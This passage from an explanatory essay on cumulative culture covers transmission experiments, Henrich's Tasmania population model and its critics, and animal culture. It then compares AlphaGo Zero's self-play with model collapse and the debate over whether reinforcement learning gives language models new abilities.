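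*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts that people can pass on a technique without understanding it, but points out that they may not know what to do if circumstances change. It borrows the example of a traveller to Larissa from Plato's *Meno*. If the usual road floods, a traveller who knows why it was the right road is better able to find another.

### A wheel that improved without better theories

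Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes another experiment Boyd took part in, which tested whether people can improve a device without understanding it any better. The researchers gave students in Lille, France, a wheel with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to position the weights so that it rolled down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The fastest wheel is a compromise between keeping the weights near the axle, which makes the wheel easier to spin so that it picks up speed sooner, and unbalancing it in the right direction, which gives it a better start.

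The students worked in fourteen chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first could see the previous student's last two settings and their results. On their final attempts, the first students' wheels took about 29 seconds to reach the bottom. The fifth students' wheels took about 25 seconds, and the fastest possible wheel would have taken a little over 23. Afterwards, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first students got an average of 4.6 right and the fifth students 4.5, so the wheels had improved without the students understanding them any better.

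In another fourteen chains, each student could also write down a theory for the next student. This hardly affected the speed of the wheels, because few of the theories were any good. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 got one about keeping the weights near the axle, 17 got one about balance, only 6 got one that covered both, and 18 got an irrelevant one. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse, apparently because they tried fewer kinds of wheel. Teaching someone a partial explanation can therefore make it harder for them to find the rest.

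Olivier Morin, who wasn't involved in the study, told Scientific American that an imperfect understanding is still an understanding, and that learners "do not tinker at random". The students avoided settings that would have made both the start and the spin worse. Other researchers have also disputed the result. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites a second study with the same set-up, in which people who understood the technology improved it more. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* reports that some researchers think technology can't accumulate without causal thinking. The Lille students started with some sensible ideas about wheels. The experiment shows that a chain of students can improve a device without improving on those ideas, but it doesn't show that they could have improved the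 device without having those ideas to begin with.

### Whom to learn from

*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes the earliest experiments of this kind, in which Caldwell and Millen had groups of four people build towers out of spaghetti and modelling clay. As newcomers gradually replaced the original members, the towers got taller.

In 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues tested whether the number of people a learner can learn from affects how well skills are passed on. They arranged students in chains of ten generations, with five students in each generation. In some chains, each student could learn from one member of the previous generation, and in others from all five. When the task was to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software, performance improved over the generations in the chains where students could learn from five people,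 but not in those where they could learn from only one. For another task, the researchers trained the first generation to tie difficult knots. Later generations lost some of this skill, and lost it faster when each learner had only one person to copy. A learner with five people to learn from can copy the best of them or combine techniques from several.

People can also preserve ways of thinking by choosing whom to learn from. In 2022 Bill Thompson and colleagues reported an experiment with 3,450 people in 20 populations, each lasting 12 generations. The participants had to sort a sequence of numbers they couldn't see by comparing pairs, which takes much less effort with a good method than with haphazard comparisons. A few people discovered methods that computer scientists already knew, but that are difficult to explain and easy to garble. These methods tended to survive where learners could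 choose whom to learn from. Without that choice they often died out, and people settled on methods that were easier to pass on but didn't work as well. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* concludes from experiments like these that selective copying of successful solutions is enough for cumulative culture, even if nobody accurately understands why the solutions work.

If everyone copies the same successful person, they may all end up knowing the same things. *Collective minds* describes an experiment by Derex and Boyd in which groups of six tried to discover chemical compounds in a computer simulation. Some groups worked together throughout, while others split into three pairs that exchanged members twice. The split groups got further. When all six people could see each other's results, they quickly copied whoever was ahead and stopped exploring other possibilities. The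 pairs made different discoveries, and after exchanging members they could combine these into compounds that the undivided groups never reached.

### What short chains can show about centuries

The chains in Lille had five generations, but each generation lasted only five attempts, so they are no basis for estimating how quickly people improved bows or boats. Five human generations last about 125 years, roughly the interval between Tasman's and Cook's visits, which Whately thought was long enough to judge New Zealand's progress.

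The wheels were also close to their maximum speed by the end, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement would have continued. The researchers didn't give anyone 25 attempts alone, and a single patient student might have found an equally fast wheel. If so, the chains improved the wheel but didn't produce cumulative culture, which by definition goes beyond what one individual could do.

The participants got more help than most inventors do. The researchers had chosen a problem with a solution and told them exactly how well each attempt had worked. A hunter who changes his arrow poison may need several seasons to tell whether it is an improvement, and he may mistake bad luck for a weak poison. The participants had also spent years at school, so they began with far more knowledge than the first toolmakers had. Results also depend on the task, as the experiment with knots shows.

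Experiments can isolate causes. Historians can't give one country five teachers per pupil and another only one, then keep everything else the same for ten generations. Muthukrishna and colleagues could do this on a small scale, so their results are good evidence that the number of people to learn from can make a difference. Archaeologists would have to determine whether it made much difference to a particular society.

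### How many people does a skill need?

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) modeled mathematically when a skill improves and when it declines. Each generation has *N* learners, who all try to copy the most skilled person in the generation before. Most end up less skilled than that person, typically by an amount *α*, the copying loss. But the learners make different mistakes, so their results vary, and *β* measures how widely. A few, by luck, end up more skilled than the person they copied.

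Henrich assumed that the results follow a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high values. If the peak of the curve is at *a*, the best of *N* people has an average skill of

*z*ₕ = *a* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The next generation copies this person and typically falls short by *α*, so its curve peaks at *z*ₕ − *α*. The curve keeps its shape, so the average moves by the same amount as the peak:

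change in average skill = (*z*ₕ − *α*) − *a* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

Copying loss pulls the average down, while having many people to choose from pulls it up. The two balance when ln *N* = *α*/*β* − 0.577, so the number of learners needed to break even is

*N*\* = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

If *α*/*β* is 5, this is e^4.423, or about 83 people. If *α*/*β* is 7, it is e^6.423, or about 616. The table also shows what happens to skills of different difficulty if the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000.

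| *α*/*β* | Learners needed to break even | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9*β* | +2.5*β* |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9*β* | +0.5*β* |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9*β* | −0.5*β* |

After the fall in numbers, people keep improving at the two easier skills, though more slowly, while the hardest one starts to disappear. Varied mistakes help in this model because the best learner's lucky mistake becomes the standard for the next generation. About one learner in 149 does better than the person they copied when *α*/*β* is 5, but only about one in 1,100 does when it is 7.

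*Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (Henrich, 2006) gives the example of a grandmaster archer who scores 150 and trains a thousand novices. Their most common score is 30, with a spread (*β*) of 20, so *α* is 150 − 30 = 120 and *α*/*β* is 6. By the formula, the best novice will score about 180 (30 + 20 × 7.485) and can take over as a better grandmaster. In a class of ten, the best novice would score only about 88, and the school would decline.

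The example depends on how widely the novices' scores are spread. Henrich says that most of the novices score between 20 and 40, but a spread of 20 would put only about a third of them in that range. A spread of 10 fits his description better. With that spread, the best of a thousand novices would score only about 105, and even the large school would decline.

### What happened in Tasmania?

Henrich built his model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. The sea rose and cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool. Mainland Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets, spear-throwers and canoes made of sewn bark.

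The Tasmanians had once made some of these things and then stopped. Their ancestors were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, but only one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools then vanish from the record. Earlier Tasmanians had probably used some of them to make warm clothing, but their descendants wore wallaby skins tied over their shoulders and protected the rest of their bodies with grease and ochre.

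Henrich started from an estimate that 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. He left out children and assumed that men and women learned different skills, which gave him about 1,000 learners, or 800 without older people. While the land bridge existed, Tasmanians could also have learned from people on the mainland. A skill with *α*/*β* of 8 could have survived while the two populations were in contact, but not after the sea rose. In the model, people can also get better at easier skills during the same period, and Tasmanian stone tools did become somewhat finer.

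On this account, the Tasmanians were as intelligent and inventive as anyone else. People may have reinvented warm clothing many times, but there were too few learners for the skill to last. A group can therefore lose knowledge, or fail to gain it, even if every member is capable of learning it.

Archaeologists disagree about some of the evidence. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met refused to eat fish. But Everett Bassett has suggested that the older bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that people kept butchering seals after the fish bones disappeared, and that his model doesn't depend on fishing in particular. There is also reason to doubt the list of 24 tools. Much of what Europeans wrote about Tasmanian life dates from around 1830, when colonists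 had killed many of the people and driven others from their land, and wooden and fibre tools rarely survive.

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up certain tools because they didn't need them in their climate. Henrich compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived on a colder, windier coast and hunted similar animals. The Fuegians had bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn capes and canoes with paddles, and making one of their bone-tipped arrows took fourteen steps and seven tools. Their population was at least twice that of the Tasmanians, and they had contact with people further north. The comparison makes climate a poor explanation for the whole pattern, though it could still explain the loss of one or two tools.

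### Objections to the model

In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), the anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for what they had to do. Learning a skill takes time, and people may drop a difficult one if it is no longer worth the effort. Henrich answered that a young Tasmanian who had never seen a boomerang could find out how long it would take to learn to make one only by starting to learn. This is a good reply to the idea that each person works out for themselves how much effort a skill takes. But it doesn't rule out that the last people who could make boomerangs knew how much effort it took and decided not to teach their children.

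Henrich also tried to estimate how complex Tasmanian tools should have been. He took the most complex food-getting tool in each of four categories, such as weapons and traps, and added up their parts. He found that colder places tended to have higher scores, and that a society in Tasmania's climate should have scored about 27. Tasmania scored 7. The Tiwi, who lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, scored 6, although their climate predicted about 15. The people of Groote Eylandt, another island with the same climate, had contact with the mainland and scored close to the prediction.

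The comparison between the Tiwi and Groote Eylandt is quite persuasive, but it involves only two societies. The Andaman Islanders in the Bay of Bengal fit the argument less well, because they scored higher than expected from their climate. Henrich suggested that they might have had contact with Asia, but admitted that the evidence was thin. To explain low scores by isolation and high scores by contact, he needs a measure of contact that doesn't depend on the tools.

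Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. Many studies of small societies report that children learn mainly from their parents. In computer simulations, Vaesen found no link between population size and skill when learners copied either the most common behaviour or only a parent. Vaesen and colleagues add that a group that gets worse at a skill doesn't have to abandon it. People who used to catch 100 fish a day with nets and now catch only 90 can practise more, trade for other food or put up with the smaller catch.

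Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If a proportion *p* of learners copy the best person and the rest copy a parent, then

change in average skill = *p*[−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)].

This slows the change but leaves the break-even number the same, as long as *p* is more than zero. If *p* is zero, nothing improves, so a society where people learned only from their parents couldn't accumulate skills in this way. The paper also cites evidence that people in small societies often learn from their parents first and later copy someone more successful. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters.

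But the formula assumes that children copy their parents without loss. If they lose as much as other learners do, and half of all learners copy a parent, a skill with *α*/*β* of 5 would need about 7,000 people to avoid declining, instead of 83. This makes it easier to explain how the Tasmanians lost skills, but much harder to explain how small groups elsewhere kept them. Read and Andersson make a related objection in *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution*, that the model works only if some people have implausibly high skill.

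Comparisons between societies have given mixed results. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* compares the fishing tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tools, while Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. The pattern isn't perfect, since the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had 19 kinds, and Tikopia, with only 1,500, had 22. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* denies that the Oceania data support Henrich's model.

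*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 groups of farmers and herders, the larger groups had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. For hunter-gatherers, however, Collard, Vaesen and colleagues conclude that the environment matters most. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes Collard as reporting that more than two-thirds of all tests so far did not support the population hypothesis. In several of them, the risk of running out of food predicted hunter-gatherers' tools better than population density did.

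Henrich and colleagues object that many of these tests wrongly used the size of the group a census counts. The model is about how many people share knowledge, which can be a far larger number. A band of 50 that regularly meets its neighbours may be learning from thousands of people. The objection is reasonable, and it may explain why the pattern is clearer on islands, where the sea limits contact. It also makes the model harder to refute, because researchers seldom know who learned from whom. There is fairly good evidence that groups do better when they have more people to learn from, but population size is still only a plausible explanation for what happened in Tasmania.

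### Do other animals have cumulative culture?

Two experiments published in 2024 cast doubt on what many researchers had thought for years, that only humans could learn things from each other that they could not have invented alone.

Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box with a blue tab and a red one. A bee had to push the blue tab aside, which earned it nothing, and then push the red tab to reach sugar water. Bees that had up to 24 days to explore the box never worked this out. The researchers trained a few demonstrators by temporarily giving them an extra reward for moving the blue tab. They then paired these demonstrators with 15 untrained bees, and 5 learned to open the box without ever getting the extra reward.

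Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open and put the ball inside. None of them managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and over the next three months 14 others learned the skill.

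Both experiments show that animals can learn from others what they failed to invent themselves. But the first demonstrators learned from people who already had the solution, so neither case is a counterexample to the teaching version. The bees and chimpanzees also kept what they learned but didn't improve on it, so they showed only part of the ratchet.

In a 2017 study by Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro, homing pigeons also improved. The researchers released the birds in pairs and repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a new one. Over five generations, the pairs flew home by increasingly direct routes, and did better than birds that flew alone or always had the same partner. Nobody had shown any of them the better route. This kind of progress soon has to stop, though, because no route is shorter than a straight line.

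Wild chimpanzees may have accumulated more knowledge. In a 2024 study, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared the genes of chimpanzee populations across Africa with the behaviour researchers had recorded in each. They found that populations that had exchanged migrants within the last few thousand years were more likely to share their most complex techniques, such as using one tool to dig into a termite nest and another to fish out the termites. This suggests that connections between groups matter for chimpanzees as they do for people. The evidence is indirect because nobody saw a migrant bring a technique or another chimpanzee improve it.

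In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue that other species also accumulate inherited improvements, but only human culture can keep growing in new directions. A young leafcutter queen takes a piece of her mother's fungus when she starts a new nest, and the ants have been growing and passing on this crop for millions of years. They think human culture is different because people can imagine and communicate an unlimited range of possibilities. A person can plan a long sequence of steps, including some that are useful only because they make a later step possible. The herder's granddaughter can use knots to record a debt that nobody has paid yet. The bees needed a demonstrator to learn to push a tab that gave them nothing.

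This seems a better way to draw the line than saying that only people have cumulative culture, though open-endedness is hard to prove. Human culture has grown for a very long time, but that doesn't show it has no limit. One limit could be the time it takes to learn what earlier people discovered, since children have to master some of it before they can add anything. So far people have got around this by specialising and writing things down, so an engineer can design a carburettor without knowing how to find oil or smelt iron.

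## Do machines trained on their own output surpass their starting point?

Nobody can list everything a Tasmanian hunter or a student in Lille knew at the start. Researchers can come much closer with a computer program, because they choose its rules, training data and feedback, and can repeat the training with one of these removed. Their results seem to conflict, because a program that learned Go from its own games became stronger than any human player, but language models that learned from their own text got worse.

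### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, chooses its moves with the help of a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values. For any position, the network gives a probability to each move and estimates which player will win. DeepMind initially set the values at random, so the program's first moves were random too.

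As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, training then repeated three steps:

1. *Search.* Before each move, the program tries out 1,600 continuations. The network suggests which ones to explore and judges the positions they lead to.
2. *Play.* The program makes the moves that the search favours, for both sides. When the game ends, a scorer applies the rules and determines the winner.
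3. *Retraining.* The training software adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the search's choices and its estimates get closer to the actual results.

The retrained network then guides the next round of searches. The search always explores the move with the highest *Q* + *U*, where *Q* is the average estimate of the positions it has reached through that move, and

*U* = *cP* √(total tries) / (1 + *N*).

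*P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is how often the search has already tried it, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 tries, 99 on a move with a probability of 60% and one on a move with a probability of 10%. The first move's bonus is 0.6 × 10/100 = 0.06, and the second's is 0.1 × 10/2 = 0.5. Unless the first move looks much better so far, the search will now return to the second, and may find that the network had underrated it.

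This is how the program can improve on its own judgment. A weak network may misjudge a group of stones that is in danger, but a few moves later the stones have been captured and the position is easier to judge. The search uses that later position to correct its evaluation of the earlier one, and retraining adjusts the network to give the better answer immediately. In the terms used for the herder who invented addition, the search supplies variants, the scorer supplies the test, and the network is the memory. DeepMind also kept the program from getting worse by using a new network to produce games only after it had won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far.

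After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after three days it won all hundred games between them. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, playing 29 million games, and then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0, learned by the same method but had started from human games and used features that people had designed.

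Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. It became better than AlphaGo Zero's network at predicting what professionals would play, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. The self-taught program rediscovered many standard corner sequences and came to prefer some previously unknown ones. It was slow to learn about ladders, a way of capturing stones that people usually learn early, which also suggests that it didn't simply learn Go the way people do.

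*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) says that the network started out knowing nothing about Go. That is true of the network, but the whole program had some starting knowledge. DeepMind gave it the complete rules, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game, and built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference. The network's design suited a grid and came from earlier work on image recognition. DeepMind had also tuned the search settings in preliminary runs.

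A person could know all of this and still play Go badly. No stronger player taught AlphaGo Zero, so the teaching version of the impossibility argument fails for Go. The closed-system version also fails if the rules and scorer count as starting knowledge. If they count as input instead, a few rules and a computer can supply as much input as anyone wants.

### Why copies of copies get worse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each language model learns from text that the previous one wrote. They describe a process they call *model collapse*, in which rare content disappears first and the output eventually has little variety and barely resembles the original text.

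The main cause is that every sample is finite. Suppose a model learns the exact frequency of each word in a text, then writes 1,000 words at random with those frequencies, and the next model learns only from these. A word with a frequency of one in a thousand has a chance of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of not appearing. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a frequency of zero, and no later model can bring it back. A rare word may instead become more common for a while by chance, but if the process continues for long enough, only one word will be left. The chance that a given word is the last one left equals its original frequency, so the one-in-a-thousand word has a 99.9% chance of being lost.

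The same thing happens to measurements. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation estimates the average and spread of a fixed number of measurements, then uses those estimates to produce new ones, the spread eventually shrinks to zero. This can happen even when the estimates are right on average, because proportional errors don't cancel out. A spread that grows by half and then shrinks by half ends up at three quarters of its original size.

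The researchers tested this on language by training a small model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. They measured its *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Training on the real articles lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. The model then wrote a continuation of each short passage, and the next model trained on those continuations. When later models trained on none of the original text, their perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points. When they also trained on a random tenth of the original text, their performance fell only slightly. These models also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

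*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that later researchers proposed a similar remedy, adding generated text to the human text instead of replacing it. So the experiment shows what happens when a model's output replaces the human text it is supposed to represent, but not that generated text is harmful in itself.

### What an independent check changes

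AlphaGo Zero also learned from its own output, but the rules of Go determined who had won. If the network predicted that Black would win and White won, retraining corrected the network. Nothing in the other experiment corrected the language models. Later generations wrote passages that the first model would almost never have produced, but the experiment had no way to separate good new sentences from mistakes, so the next model learned from both.

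The data processing inequality leads us to expect this, because each model could learn about the original articles only through the previous model's text. AlphaGo Zero didn't have to preserve information from an original dataset, because it could always play another game and apply the rules again.

The two experiments also had different aims. Dropping bad moves helps a Go program win, but a language model meant to reproduce the text of Wikipedia gets worse if it loses rare words. The language models could have lost such words, including the names of small villages, even with a perfect check for grammar.

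A language model might check its own answers and train on the ones it accepts. Whether this helps depends on its generation–verification gap, which is how much more accurate the accepted answers are than its answers overall. Suppose the model answers 40% of questions correctly, and accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of every hundred answers, it accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right, and training on them could improve the model. But if it accepts 80% of the wrong answers as well, the accepted answers are still only 40% right, and it has learned nothing about which to prefer.

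Yuda Song and colleagues measured this kind of gain in *Mind the Gap* (2024). With some ways of checking, models whose original training used more computing power gained more, relative to their room for improvement. There was almost no gain on factual questions, where a model that doesn't know the answer usually can't recognise it either. On sudoku, where a finished grid is easy to check, only the largest models gained. When they repeated the process, the gains ran out after two or three rounds and the answers became less varied. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that as a reward becomes less independent of the model it trains, the gains depend more on what the model started with and on weaknesses in the evaluator.

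Andrew Zhao and colleagues used a check from outside the model in *Absolute Zero* (2025). One language model both sets itself programming problems and solves them, and a computer runs the programs to find out what they really do. If a program adds five, for example, the model may have to:

- predict what it gives for 7;
- find a number for which it gives 12;
- work out the program from a few inputs and results.

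The model gets a reward for setting a problem only if it solves that problem in some attempts but not all, and the reward is larger if it usually fails. This discourages it from setting problems that are trivial or too hard for it to solve. The best seven-billion-parameter version gained about ten percentage points on average across programming and mathematics tests.

"Zero" refers only to the problems in this last stage of training. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, including a lot of code, so it is a much less extreme case than AlphaGo Zero. The experiment shows that a learner can set its own exercises, but not how much of the resulting skill was new.

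### Does reinforcement learning add anything to a language model?

In *reinforcement learning*, a program makes attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers often train language models this way on mathematics problems with known answers. The model tries each problem several times, and a separate program rewards the attempts that end with the right answer. The *base model* is the model before this training. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether the trained model can do anything that its base model couldn't.

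Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared the two using *pass@k*, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem each time,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters. Before training, a model solves the first problem 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second. The trained model does better on average with one attempt at each problem, but with enough attempts the untrained model will probably solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

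| | Pass@1 (average) | Pass@256 (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

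The base models could reason their way to correct answers rather than just guess them. Yue and colleagues took the hardest problems the base model had solved in one test, read the reasoning behind its correct answers, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems. They also found that a base model learned new ways of solving problems when it trained on solutions written by a stronger model, a method called *distillation*.

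This result strongly supports the teaching version, because the learner with a teacher went beyond its starting point while the learner with only a check apparently didn't.

But pass@*k* counts a problem as solved if any of the base model's attempts is correct, even if the model can't identify which one. A student who hands in 256 answers, one of them right, doesn't know the answer in the ordinary sense. By Rule and Piantadosi's measure, picking one right answer out of 256 takes log₂ 256 = 8 bits, and picking one out of two takes 1 bit. So a model that goes from being right once in 256 attempts to being right half the time has gained 7 bits on that problem from the check, without needing a teacher.

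Standard training of this kind has a theoretical limit, though as with Fodor's claim about concepts, it hardly restricts what the model can learn. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, the training can't produce any output that had a probability of exactly zero at the start, but language models normally give every possible text some probability, however small. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random symbols would contain the right solution after an astronomical number of attempts.

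AlphaGo Zero's untrained network also gave every move some probability. If winning takes 100 good moves and a random player has a one in 200 chance of finding each, its chance of winning is about one in 10²³⁰. Sampling that network 256 times, or even a trillion times, could not have revealed champion-level play. Reinforcement learning can therefore go far beyond anything the starting network would realistically produce. The dispute is about whether it does so in language models.

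### Why a problem can be too hard to learn from

Many training methods compare a group of attempts at the same problem, often eight, and favour those that did better than average. If all eight fail, there is nothing to favour. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) gives the chance that a group contains both successes and failures as

1 − (1 − *p*)⁸ − *p*⁸.

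If the model solves a problem half the time, 99% of groups are mixed. If it solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, about 8% are mixed. If it solves the problem once in ten thousand attempts, fewer than 0.1% are mixed.

The same paper describes training models on physics problems in which a familiar formula stops being valid. Training raised a small model to the level of the larger DeepSeek V4 Flash, but it rarely fixed a kind of mistake that the base model had made in all 64 attempts. Changing the reward or training for longer didn't help. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that a model learned a new action once it had seen enough groups of attempts in which that action succeeded. The researchers could calculate the required number of groups before training, and the calculation held for models of different sizes.

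Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent is always at about the same level. Even when AlphaGo Zero played randomly, one side won each game, so there was always something to learn from. The difficulty of a mathematics problem doesn't adjust to the student's level in this way. *Absolute Zero* is one attempt to give language models the same advantage, by rewarding them for setting problems of the right difficulty.

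*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tries another solution. Its method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then trains it with reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 in several model families. Because the model had a teacher, the result isn't evidence against the teaching version of the argument.

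### Replies to Yue and the state of the dispute

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 often falls but think it is a poor measure of whether a model has learned anything new. A problem that the model solves in one attempt out of eight already has a pass@256 of almost 100%. More training on it can't raise that number, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which can cause it to fail at other problems. In one experiment, training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

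The total can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve some new problems. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable during training, though later a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. When they trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard tests. With no correct answers to reinforce, this training could only make the failed answers less likely, which makes other answers more likely.

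The second result is better evidence than the first. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the problems that seemed unsolvable may have been solvable with more attempts.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that new abilities can come from combining old ones. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will get them all right about once in 170,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the whole problem about 35% of the time. Training has then put the solution within practical reach, even though the model could already do each step some of the time. People advance in a similar way when they practise parts of a skill separately, so it would be odd to say that such a model had learned nothing.

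*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined a model's internal activity during training and found 13 patterns that weren't associated with reasoning at first but were by the end. According to the paper, training seems to have built them from scratch. That may be right, but new internal patterns don't prove that the model can solve new problems.

The most detailed evidence on the other side comes from Yang (2026), an independent researcher. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang compared 20 published models with the models they were trained from and divided each improvement into three parts: finishing more often before reaching the length limit, being right more often when finished, and solving problems that the base model had finished and got wrong all eight times. To allow for luck, Yang subtracted from the third part the problems that only the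 base model solved.

The last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, about five (3.5%) held up when Yang tried them again or read the solutions. Much of the improvement under tight limits was due to length. On one group of problems where training had helped, the base models scored 44% and the trained models 68% with a tight limit, but the base models scored 80% with a limit sixteen times as long. However, the starting models had already learned from stronger models' solutions, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

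The check also may not be responsible for every improvement. Yang cites experiments in which even spurious rewards, which have little to do with the right answers, produced much of the usual gain. In those cases, training must have brought out something the model could already do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that some test problems may have been in the training text, which makes it hard to tell reasoning from memory.

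That survey calls the dispute unresolved, and *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) says it is still unclear how far models can learn completely new skills. The best-supported view seems to be that present methods mostly make language models more reliable at what they could already sometimes do, and occasionally extend their abilities a little. This view describes the methods people have tried and doesn't prove a limit on reinforcement learning in general, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) says of its own similar results. The survey of reasoning models reports that ProRL, a longer training programme, kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult tasks but levelled off on others.

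### Games supply free information

The computational linguist Anna Rogers thinks Go is a misleading example for language. Her post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026), responds to an influential essay by Richard Sutton, which argued that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Go was one of his examples. Rogers replies that a Go program can produce any number of games, choose which positions to learn from, and get equally reliable information from all of them. A text, in her account, exists only because someone wrote it, and its quality depends on why they wrote it.

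She accepts that a language model can generate useful practice material. For example, it can write thousands of summaries to learn what a summary looks like. But this improves only the form of its answers. It can't supply the facts that belong in the summaries, or teach itself how people have started to use a word this year. In principle it could learn from the world directly, but she points out that if a company trained a chatbot on its customers, the customers would bear the consequences of the chatbot's mistakes.

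Rogers's objection is right about much of what people want language models to know. A model can't learn a new mayor's name through self-play, just as the herder can't work out how many goats are in the far valley by thinking. But Rogers limits her claim to subjects where human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to learn, and she excludes physics and abstract logic. So her objection doesn't apply to proofs or programs that a computer can check.

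A model that depends on people for information can also come to know more than they do. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of a medical report that describes a patient's confusion and tremors, then states the level of ammonia in the blood. The doctor who wrote the report only had to copy the laboratory's result, but a model learning to predict the next word has to guess it from the symptoms. With enough reports, the model could become better at this than any of the doctors who wrote them. The reports contain observations as well as the doctors' opinions, so the model isn't limited to what the doctors concluded.

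### Proofs that nobody had written

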